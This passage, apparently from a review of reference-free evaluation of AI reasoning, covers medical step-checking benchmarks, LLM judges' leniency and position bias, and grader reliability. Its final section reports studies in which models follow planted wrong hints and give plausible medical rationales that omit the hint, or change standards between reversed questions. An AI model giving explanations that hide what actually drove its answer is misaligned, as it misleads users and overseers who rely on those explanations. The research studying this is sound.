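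Traces in which the model corrects itself are also hard to score. A reasoning model might write F's premise and then add that the premise is backwards. If a checker gives the false step a single low score, that score doesn't show whether the model later retracted the step.

#### Clinical steps

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests step checkers on medical reasoning. In one example, the fifth step of a trace includes a made-up blood test result. Two later steps rely on it, yet the final diagnosis, a kind of tumour called an immature teratoma, is correct. Comparing the diagnosis with an answer key would not reveal the made-up result, but a checker that compared the fifth step with the patient's notes could catch it.

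The test has 6,500 questions, each with a correct trace and a corrupted copy. Language models inserted 14 types of error, and 86 physicians from Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. A checker labels every step, and its score is the average of two F1 values, one for finding bad steps and one for recognising good ones. Accepting every step scores 38.5 out of 100, and labelling steps by coin toss would score about 49.

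| Checker | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 6,870 similar questions | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 73.7 |
| Best process reward model trained on maths | 62.7 |
| Open medical models, prompted (average) | 54.8 |
| Open reasoning models, prompted (average) | 53.8 |

On average, the open models did little better than a coin flip. They also failed in opposite ways. QwQ-32B caught 86% of the bad steps but accepted only 16% of the good ones, while Meditron3-8B caught 10% of the bad steps and accepted 96% of the good ones. The maths-trained model found under a third of the clinical errors.

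The small trained model did best overall, but even it was poor at finding omissions. It detected 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers, but only 68.8% of those with a missed safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Overlap metrics showed the reverse pattern and were best at finding missing steps. This makes sense because a reference text lists what should be there, while a checker without one has to work out for itself what is missing.

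The 86.6 probably overstates the model's performance. The model trained on errors produced by the same procedure as the test's, so it may have partly learned what an inserted error looks like. Zheng and colleagues also accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models agreed with it, and dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions for lack of this agreement. This may have removed some cases where a physician could see a fault, or a defence, that language models could not.

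Two training methods try to reward steps in medical reasoning for something other than their results. In *FaithMed* (2026), a judge scores each step against the criteria relevant to it, such as how well the model appraised the evidence it had just found. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) notes that several routes through a clinical guideline can fit the same patient, which it calls path multiplicity. It rewards a model's route by comparing it with several plausible ones and averaging the results. If the guideline has a route like V's, this should penalize V less than a single reference would, but the method still depends on references.

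### Asking a language model for a grade

The simplest way to judge reasoning without a reference is to ask a capable model to score it. In one test, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 a question, a response and one example of the format, and asked for a score from 1 ("incomprehensible and wrong") to 5 ("clear and correct"). They then tried instructions loosely based on the Socratic method, an approach they call SocREval. One version told GPT-4 to write an analysis of the response before scoring it, and another told it to answer the question itself first. The full version combined both instructions with a reminder to consider the explanation as well as the answer.

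They compared the scores with experts' ratings of 756 traces from the ROSCOE study. The figures are again Somers' D values, where 0 means no better than guessing.

| Instruction | School maths | Everyday inference (e-SNLI) | Reading with counting (DROP) | Common sense (Cosmos QA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Analyse first | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
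| Answer first | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Full version | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The full version cost about twice as much to run and matched or beat the best ROSCOE metrics that used human references. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 overrated the reasoning behind wrong answers, and the full version reduced this problem.

Answering first helped most in maths, where the grader can compare the final number with its own. On the other three sets of questions, it raised the correlation by at most 0.07. A grader that answers first is in effect writing its own reference. For the breathless patient, GPT-4 would probably write something like R, and a grader told to take that answer into account might then mark V down, this time against a reference that no expert had approved.

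GPT-4 is an old model, but newer ones can have the same weakness. Sun, Zuo and colleagues warn in *FACT-E* that a model evaluating its own reasoning may confidently call a trace coherent even when one step doesn't follow from the previous one. In MedThink-Bench, the judge that wasn't given expert steps also gave every model a high score.

*Hard2Verify* shows how far the problem depends on the strength of the grader. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve problems from recent mathematics olympiads, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions. They had the official solutions to hand, but judged whether each step was correct and properly justified. They also counted as wrong any step that depended on an earlier mistake. The main measure is balanced F1. If *a* is the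 share of good steps that a checker accepts and *r* is the share of bad steps that it rejects, then

balanced F1 = 2ar / (a + r)

A checker that accepts everything scores 0, and a coin toss scores 0.5. Among the 29 checkers, GPT-5 came first with 0.86. GPT-4.1 scored 0.25, because it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 14% of the wrong ones. Weak checkers generally approved nearly everything. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 37.3 out of 100 at finding the first error here, compared with 78.3 on easier maths solutions.

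### Proof checkers

In formal mathematics, a grader can avoid these judgements altogether. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can test every inference against fixed logical rules. For example, there are different ways to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. One proof adds the list of numbers to the same list in reverse, which gives n pairs that each total n + 1. Another shows that the formula works for 1, and that if it works for any number, it also works for the next. The two proofs have hardly a sentence in common, but Lean will accept either once someone has written it formally. It would also accept a third proof that nobody had thought of.

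A proof checker tests every step against formal rules instead of a reference proof, so it can accept any valid route to the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should assess the validity of intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one the author meant to prove, so a person still has to read that part. Ordinary prose also has to be translated into formal language before it can be checked. When Lee and Hockenmaier wrote their survey, they knew of no attempt to use tools like Lean to evaluate written traces on complex problems.

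Some of the clinical case can be put into this form. In the made-up figures used earlier, the odds of a clot start at 1 to 9, surgery and a swollen calf together multiply them by 6, and a scan is worth doing above a 15% chance. A proof checker could confirm that R's premises lead to a 40% chance, which is enough to justify the scan. If F's writer thinks that surgery and a swollen calf *divide* the odds by 6, the chance is under 2%, and the checker would reject the decision to scan. But if the writer then changes the conclusion to "send her home", the checker accepts the whole argument. Logic alone can't show that the factor should be 6. That comes from studies of patients, and the 15% threshold comes from weighing the harm of a missed clot against the risks of the scan.

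V is even harder to formalise. It depends on facts it leaves out, such as that pneumonia would usually show on the film, and on the absence of other facts. If her notes also mentioned a chronic lung disease that had kept her oxygen low for years, V's argument would be much weaker, although everything it claims would still be true. In medicine, adding a premise often undermines a good inference in this way, although it can never invalidate a valid deduction. A checker would therefore need a list of everything that might matter about a patient and how much each item matters, and no such list exists.

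### Tracing each step back to the case

In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to keep some of the rigour of a proof checker while allowing weaker inferences. They used a language model only for small local judgements and combined these with a fixed procedure.

The program first splits the trace into segments, with the case itself as segment 1. It then forms premise sets of one or two earlier segments and has the language model label how well each set supports a later segment, using one of four labels. "Entailment" means the premises establish the segment, and "implied" means they make it plausible without establishing it. "Neutral" and "contradiction" have their usual meanings. The "implied" label is the main change from ordinary entailment checking, and it means abductive steps like V's can pass.

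Only entailment and implied links count as support. The program keeps an implied link only if its nearest premise is one or two segments back, because distant weak links often reflect little more than a shared topic.

Suppose V's writer had gone on a little too long:

1. (The case notes)
2. Her oxygen is low.
3. Her lungs are clear on the film.
4. Pneumonia probably doesn't explain the low oxygen.
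5. So a clot must be excluded.
6. She is worried about her job.
7. A sedative would help her breathing.

The program works backwards from each segment. To support segment 5, it needs at least one set of premises that makes the segment plausible, which is the "or" part of the search. Here, segments 2 and 4 together do this. Every premise in the chosen set must also be supported, which is the "and" part. Segments 2 and 3 come straight from the notes, and segment 4 rests on them. Every branch traces back to the notes, so the program labels segment 5 *supported*.

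Nothing earlier supports segment 6, so it is an *orphan*. Segment 6 is a candidate premise for segment 7, because a worried patient might breathe more easily with a sedative. But segment 6 has no support, so segment 7 is *unsupported*, and the program flags both.

The outcome for F depends on the language model's accuracy on medical questions. A good model should not link surgery and a swollen calf to "embolism unlikely", so the program would flag that segment. However, the program might still label the decision to scan as supported, because surgery and a swollen calf are good reasons for a scan. The search accepts any adequate support in the trace, whether or not the writer relied on it.

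### UroReason

To test the method on medicine, Kohli and colleagues built UroReason from 40 real cases in paediatric urology. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recommended the next clinical step in each case and explained why. Two physicians judged the resulting 305 segments and found 160 correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain. Uncertain segments were vague, hedged or only partly true. Kohli and colleagues counted these as bad because a half-true statement can still mislead a doctor.

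Four open-weight models then checked each trace in two ways. As direct judges, they read the case and the trace and labelled every segment. In the graph method, they labelled only the links. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of all 305 segments that each checker classified correctly.

| Model and method | Good segments accepted | Bad segments rejected | Balanced F1 | Correct overall |
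|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct | 95% | 21% | 0.34 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, graph | 53% | 64% | 0.58 | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, direct | 98% | 10% | 0.19 | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, graph | 56% | 59% | 0.57 | 57% |
| Gemma 4, direct | 99% | 23% | 0.37 | 63% |
| Gemma 4, graph | 52% | 61% | 0.56 | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 96% | 4% | 0.08 | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B, graph | 59% | 51% | 0.55 | 55% |

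The direct judges accepted far too many bad segments. Qwen3-30B rejected only 6 of the 145, so its approval was almost no evidence that a segment was good. The graph method caught more than half of the bad segments with every model, and Kohli and colleagues conclude that it is the more reliable signal.

The improvement is smaller than it looks from the balanced F1 scores. The graph method scored between 0.55 and 0.58, while a coin toss would score 0.5. It caught more bad segments largely because it flagged more segments overall, including 41% to 48% of the good ones. Two of the four models classified fewer segments correctly with the graph than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a direct judge had a balanced F1 of 0.56, against 0.58 for the best graph result, but it classified 67% of the segments correctly, more than any version of the graph method. A stricter prompt might also have made the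 direct judges flag more segments, but the study used only one prompt for them in medicine.

The method did relatively worse in maths. On 100 solutions from *Hard2Verify*, the two GPT-OSS models scored 0.68 and 0.67 as direct judges but 0.63 and 0.65 with the graph. The weaker judges still improved with the graph. Gemma 4 rose from 0.53 to 0.68 and Qwen3-30B from 0.47 to 0.60. The best result, 0.72, came from DeepSeek V4 Flash as a direct judge. The same judge scored only 0.43 on UroReason. Apparently, a strong model can follow an explicit chain of deductions well enough without help, but in medicine it more readily accepts reasoning that sounds right.

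Segments failed the graph check for different reasons in the two subjects. In maths, orphans and unsupported segments were about equally common. In medicine, 38% to 46% of segments were orphans and only 6% to 10% were unsupported. Kohli and colleagues take this to mean that medical reasoning fails mainly through claims that aren't connected to anything in the case. That may be partly true, but the physicians had approved many of the flagged segments. An orphan may be a claim that rests on common medical knowledge, which a doctor wouldn't write down. If so, the program faces the same difficulty that makes coherence so subjective.

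In one case, a patient had recovered from testicular pain, and the examination found a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urinary opening. The model's trace ended with the claim that no further imaging was needed. The program labelled this claim unsupported because every line of reasoning leading to it relied on a weak earlier claim. The physicians also rejected it, but because the patient needed a yearly ultrasound to track the size of the testis. That fact appears nowhere in the trace, so the program reached the right verdict without the medical reason for it. The program also flagged two statements that the physicians had marked correct, including one that an emergency was unlikely, and accepted an explanation that they had found too vague.

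Kohli and colleagues note that "supported" describes the structure of a trace and doesn't mean true. If an early premise is false and the rest follows from it, the later segments can all pass. The language model that labels the links may also make mistakes. The medical evidence comes from one specialty, two physicians in the same clinical setting, and text written by a single 4-billion-parameter model. A larger model would probably make fewer obvious errors and write more fluent explanations, which might leave fewer orphans for the program to find and make the remaining errors harder for a direct judge to notice.

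## How reliable the graders are, human and machine

On UroReason, the physicians accepted only about half of the reasoning steps, which showed that the judges were too lenient. The same judges would have looked reliable on a test with mostly good reasoning, because a judge that accepts nearly every step will usually agree with a physician who accepts most of them.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose two graders each accept 90 of 100 steps. If they chose at random, they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the steps and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 18% their real agreement covers:

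κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or only 0.22. Counting the steps shows why it is so low.

| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A accepts | 83 | 7 |
| Grader A rejects | 7 | 3 |

Each grader rejected ten steps, but they agreed on only three. For finding bad steps, the chance-corrected agreement of 0.22 is therefore more informative than the raw agreement of 86%.

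Chance agreement depends on how often graders accept steps. If both graders accepted half the steps, chance agreement would be 50%, and 86% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. In the Dutch hospital records, where reviewers agreed on 76% of cases but had a kappa of 0.28, chance agreement must have been about 67%. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a smaller gap, with 80% raw agreement between a judge and experts and a kappa of 0.59. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between tests with very different shares of bad steps, and a study should report the full table of counts if it can.

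### An audit of 21 judges

The largest check of this kind comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. (This is Justin Norman, not the Norman who reviewed research on clinical reasoning in 2005.) They collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each item, a judge read two responses and chose the better one. The items came from three benchmarks:

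- MT-Bench, where experts stated which of two chatbot answers they preferred and could call a tie
- JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, for example in maths or coding
- RewardBench, where one response in each pair already has the label "chosen" and the other "rejected"

On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with the experts was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points above its kappa. Jiang and colleagues cite this gap as a reason to report chance-corrected agreement for any medical rubric that relies on LLM judges.

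That advice is good, but chance probably explains only part of the gap. If the three possible verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Norman and colleagues report about 0.48, probably because their raw figure leaves out the items the experts called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose a quarter of the items are ties and a judge never calls one. If it agrees with the experts on 85% of the other items, it agrees on 64% overall. Chance agreement is then 37.5%, and kappa is 0.42. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the gap averaged only about 10 points, close to what chance correction alone would produce. So it would be wrong to subtract 33 to 41 points from the raw agreement in other studies.

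The audit also tested whether judges repeat their verdicts. A judge that always prefers the rationale it reads first looks perfectly consistent if it always sees R before V. Swapping the order would reveal the bias. Qwen 3 8B had a milder position bias. Its repeat reliability was 0.99, the highest in the study, yet it chose the response in its favoured position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, swapping the two responses changed 37% of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also very consistent and chose its favoured position about 63% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias, and swapping changed only 2% of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

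A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The highest kappas are encouraging for checking answers that are objectively right or wrong. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a judge can recognise sound clinical reasoning that takes an unexpected route, as V does.

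### Narrower questions

Graders may agree more if they have less to decide at once. They could answer yes or no to "Does the rationale correctly state how surgery affects the chance of a clot?" instead of rating F's soundness from 1 to 5. CheckEval, a method that Lee and colleagues published in 2025, splits broad criteria into questions like this. According to Jiang and colleagues, it raised average agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45, and its scores still correlated strongly with human judgements.

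Jiang and colleagues point out that the 0.45 is a gain in raw agreement, which counts matching answers without subtracting those expected by chance. Yes/no questions produce more matches even if the grading doesn't improve. Two graders who choose at random among five ratings agree 20% of the time. If they choose at random between yes and no, they agree 50% of the time, or 82% if each says yes to 90% of the questions. The change of format alone could therefore raise raw agreement by 0.30 to 0.62.

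Some of the improvement in agreement from using yes/no rubrics is probably real. Google Research compared yes/no rubrics with rating scales for grading answers to health questions. The yes/no rubrics produced a higher intraclass correlation and took about half the time. Unlike raw agreement, intraclass correlation doesn't rise just because graders have fewer options.

### Good on some criteria, poor on others

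An average across criteria can hide the criteria on which a judge is unreliable. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with six Rwandan clinicians. Both groups graded answers that models and other clinicians had written to community health workers' questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including logical reasoning, omissions, likelihood of harm and understanding of local conditions.

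| Judge | Criteria on which it matched the clinicians | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Mostly harsher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | Mostly more lenient |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Mixed |

A "match" means that the judge's expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. This is a weak test, because graders with the same average can disagree about every response. If a judge gives F a 5 and V a 1, and a clinician does the opposite, both average 3. Response by response, the average weighted kappa was 0.22 between judges and clinicians, 0.32 between clinicians, and 0.53 between judges. The judges therefore shared habits that the clinicians didn't have. For example, nearly all the judges gave every response full marks for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians found some bias.

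The result looks much worse than HealthBench's, where GPT-4.1 reportedly matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested. Williams and colleagues suggest that the rubrics may partly explain the difference, because HealthBench uses yes/no questions written for each conversation. They gave their judges a general rubric and only four examples of human scores, so better instructions might also have helped.

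Length affected some AI judges' ratings more than the clinicians'. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.2 for the clinicians and GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, length had almost no effect on any judge. But they tested side-by-side choices instead of ratings, and length may affect a judge in one format but not in the other.

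In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) cite the Rwandan study as a reason to validate a judge separately on each criterion. Six physicians used a scale from 0 to 3 to score models' second opinions on difficult published cases. The researchers then tuned the instructions for their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on some of the cases and tested the judge on others.

| Criterion | Average error before tuning | Average error after tuning |
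|---|---|---|
| Management plan | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Tuning did not change the judge's error on the criterion closest to the quality of a rationale. That error, 0.89, is large on this scale. A judge that gave every text a 2 without reading it would be off by at most one point, except where a physician had given 0. The actual judge later gave 90% of the final reports full marks for coherence, which is weak evidence that their reasoning was coherent. The error figures are also uncertain, because the physician sample was limited and the published errors appear to be averages over fewer than ten ratings.

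Small models can be extremely lenient judges of bad answers. *CLExEval* gave four judges 142 outputs that physicians had failed on at least one dimension, along with the correct diagnoses. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of them, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B passed every one for which it returned a valid score. These are weak judges by current standards. The test also contained only failures, so a judge that failed everything would have scored perfectly.

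There is less evidence on judges that score clinical notes with R-IDEA. The program trained on trainees' notes covers only two of R-IDEA's four domains. Jiang and colleagues say that R-IDEA's reliability on model outputs is still unknown, despite its good measured reliability on doctors' notes. Reliability on model outputs is hard to establish because the scores are near the maximum. If two graders each picked 78 of o1-preview's 80 responses at random and gave them full marks, they would agree on about 95% of the responses by chance.

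### Several judges at once

Combining judges could cancel out their individual faults. In the Rwandan study, the best jury matched the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. But Williams and colleagues had chosen that jury's weights to fit the clinicians' scores on the same data. A jury that gave all five judges equal weight matched the clinicians on only one criterion.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges voted on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority verdict had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, about the same as Gemini alone at 0.75. By criterion, the jury's kappa ranged from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral".

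Voting helps when judges make different mistakes. If all of them miss the same fault in F, the majority will miss it too. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found a similar pattern in a sample of 50 items. All four judges were more permissive than the stricter of two independent clinicians about whether an answer showed appropriate uncertainty, and adding judges didn't bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'. Accepting an answer only if every judge approved it looked more promising, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

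### Human graders

Clinicians are the usual standard for testing an LLM judge, but their judgments vary. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. The comparison is rough because the second panel scored only 30 cases. Still, a model that disagrees with one expert may agree with another.

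Some disagreement comes from leniency, which means giving higher marks than other graders would for the same work. Suppose one doctor scores R, V and F at 8, 7 and 3 on R-IDEA, and another scores them at 6, 5 and 1. Their marks are perfectly correlated, but the first doctor passes V and the second fails it. Correlation doesn't measure leniency. Leniency can also distort a comparison between models and doctors if different graders score the models' responses and the doctors' responses. The simplest remedy is to have the same people grade all the responses in random order, without knowing who wrote them.

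Even then, style can reveal who wrote an answer. In the Rwandan study, the odds of clinicians giving a higher rating were 2.65 times as great for answers by fellow clinicians. Williams and colleagues call this bias, but some of the preference could be justified if local clinicians gave advice better suited to Rwanda.

Graders also let an overall impression affect their ratings of separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of soldiers' physique, intelligence and character rose and fell together more than seemed plausible. *CLExEval* reports a correlation of 0.69 between ratings for depth of justification and diagnostic precision, and concludes that diagnostic success is closely tied to the depth of the explanation. But the same graders scored both, so the correlation could also arise because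 they rated explanations more generously when those explanations led to the right diagnosis.

This last possibility is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists case histories of patients who had been harmed. Each history had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower for the permanent versions.

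A grader who knows that the breathless woman did have a clot may therefore grade F too generously, and one who knows she had something else may grade R too harshly. Outcome bias may also have affected the Dutch study of hospital records, because the same internists looked for reasoning faults and decided whether the diagnosis was wrong. They may have found more faults in cases that ended badly.

The judge in *AI Consilium* scores one criterion at a time and is given the correct diagnosis only when it grades the final conclusion, which should reduce both effects. Human graders could do the same, for example by scoring the reasoning in every response before they see any outcomes.

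### How many cases a score needs

Even perfect graders would need many cases to measure a reasoner's general ability, because success on one clinical problem correlates only weakly with success on another. This is called case specificity, and it probably arises because each problem requires different knowledge.

If r is the reliability of a single case, the formula given earlier for alpha also shows how reliability grows with the number of cases, and is called the Spearman-Brown formula. When r is 0.1, a test needs 36 cases to reach a reliability of 0.8, and many tests of AI reasoning have fewer.

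| Cases | Example | Reliability if r = 0.1 | Reliability if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The weighted rubrics of Ismail and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 20 | The R-IDEA comparison of o1-preview with doctors | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 40 | *CLExEval* and UroReason | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 500 | MedThink-Bench | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These values of r come from people and may not apply to models. Reliability also depends on how much the reasoners differ. For three leading models with similar abilities, r could be well below 0.1, and a benchmark would then need far more than 36 cases to rank them.

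A large number of ratings can make a benchmark look bigger than it is. The 5,600 expert scores in *CLExEval* come from 40 cases, and the 184 criteria used by Ismail and colleagues come from only five cases. A model that misunderstands a case will fail many of the criteria for that case at once.

Adding graders helps less than adding cases. Suppose 10% of the variation in single-case scores comes from lasting differences between models, 60% from how well each model happens to suit each case, and 30% from grader error. The expected reliability is then:

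| Design | Gradings per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases, one grader each | 10 | 0.53 |
| 10 cases, three graders each | 30 | 0.59 |
| 30 cases, one grader each | 30 | 0.77 |

With the same amount of grading, tripling the cases improves reliability four times as much as tripling the graders. Some cases still need a second grader, because otherwise researchers can't measure grader error.

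A small benchmark can still reveal faults. One case is enough to show that a model can overlook a falling blood marker of heart strain. But a gap of a few points between two models over five cases is poor evidence that one reasons better than the other.

### Judging research proposals

Researchers choosing between proposals for future work have no answer key, whereas in medicine a later test or the course of the illness can often show which diagnosis was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model's choices matched expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Assuming 50% agreement by chance, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.20 and 0.54.

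With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts. So the best model did barely better than guessing, and it may have been a little lucky, since it was the best of several. Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the test in November and found that newer models did no better, with two scoring near chance and one below it. A score slightly below 50% could also be luck.

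The labels are expert opinions, so a model could in principle lose marks for a correct answer because the experts missed something. But a model with better judgement than the experts would probably still agree with them when one proposal was clearly worse, so it should score well above chance.

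## Whether the written reasoning is how the answer was reached

Graders who agreed perfectly could establish that R is sound, but not why its writer ordered the scan. The writer may have considered the surgery and the swollen calf, or may have followed the ward's rule of scanning every breathless surgical patient and written R afterwards. A language model may also reach its answer without relying on its written rationale. It usually writes the rationale first, but if the question alone already makes one answer far more likely than the others, the rationale may only justify that answer.

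### When faithfulness matters

The difference can affect what the doctor does with the next patient. Suppose a man has an obvious asthma attack a few days after surgery, and his calves are normal. A doctor who follows the ward's rule will scan him, while one who weighs the evidence probably won't. R therefore needs to be faithful if we want to use it to predict what its writer will do next or to find hidden errors. If a model recommended the scan because a referral letter said "probable clot", a reader of R would not learn this.

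Faithfulness matters much less to a doctor who only has to decide whether to scan this woman. Recent surgery and a swollen calf are good reasons for the scan, regardless of why the writer mentioned them.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. In their hypothetical example, a program highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn when to trust the program and make better decisions, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how it reaches its answers.

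Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a yes-or-no standard. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find a case where the two differ. They suggest asking how faithful the explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a kind of input. A model's rationales might be faithful enough for calculating drug doses but not for making diagnoses. The paper leaves open how to measure this, and most researchers have tried to do so by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

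### Planting a hint

One test is to add a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer but the rationale doesn't mention the hint, the rationale is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023, when they showed that features of a prompt could influence models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a false hint to 100 MedQA questions, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" where B was wrong.

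| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A model might reasonably treat such a line as reliable information from the examiner. But ChatGPT-5 and Gemini then gave medical reasons for the wrong answer, as if the hint had played no part. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint, but a mention at least warns the reader. The researchers searched for mentions by keyword, which could miss subtle ones, and they asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning.

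An older trick, in which the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was B, had almost no effect. The models wrongly chose B on the test question only 1% to 2% of the time. A model that is swayed by one influence can therefore be almost unaffected by another.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete but still describe part of the real process. They tested three small models with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". For some of the rationales that didn't mention the hint, they replaced the whole text with three dots. In many of their tests, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the text had influenced the answer even without mentioning the hint.

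They also sampled many rationales for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 rationales mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and under 50% for the other two. Even a rate near 90% can mean that most rationales leave the hint out. If each rationale has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will do so 89% of the time, but someone who reads only one will usually see no mention of it. When the researchers put the hint in formatting or metadata, extra samples hardly helped.

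Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the rationale doesn't mention it. They took rationales that a DeepSeek model had written under the influence of a hint, pasted the opening sentences under the same question without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The model also wrote "Wait", often a sign of a second thought, 30% less frequently when it had a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". The written steps help produce the answer, but the hint influences which steps the model writes, and a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness would not capture both effects.

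### Reversing the question

Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions under ordinary prompts. It used 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no, citing their hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south" means little between continents. Each rationale looks passable alone, but the model changed its standard between the questions, which let it answer no both times.

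Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted only large, systematic contradictions. These occurred in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Different wording might also lead a model to recall different facts, which could explain many of the contradictions. But for the typical model, about 18% of the contradictory pairs involved a change of argument without a change of facts. The researchers also found signs of the bias inside a model before it had started its rationale.

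A low rate is only weak evidence of faithfulness. The doctor who follows the ward's rule never contradicts it, yet R misdescribes how that doctor decides. The test also works best when each question has one defensible answer. A model that gives R one time and V another hasn't contradicted itself, because both are good reasons for the same scan.

### Deleting a step

If a step contributed to the answer, removing it might change the answer. Afolabi and colleagues asked their three models for up to five reasoning steps per question, each with a short quotation from the case. They then blanked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked again. On average, the answer changed for 10% to 12% of the steps.

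| Model | Accuracy before | Average accuracy after a deletion | Deletions that made a right answer wrong | Deletions that made a wrong answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 78% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 84% | 9% | 22% |

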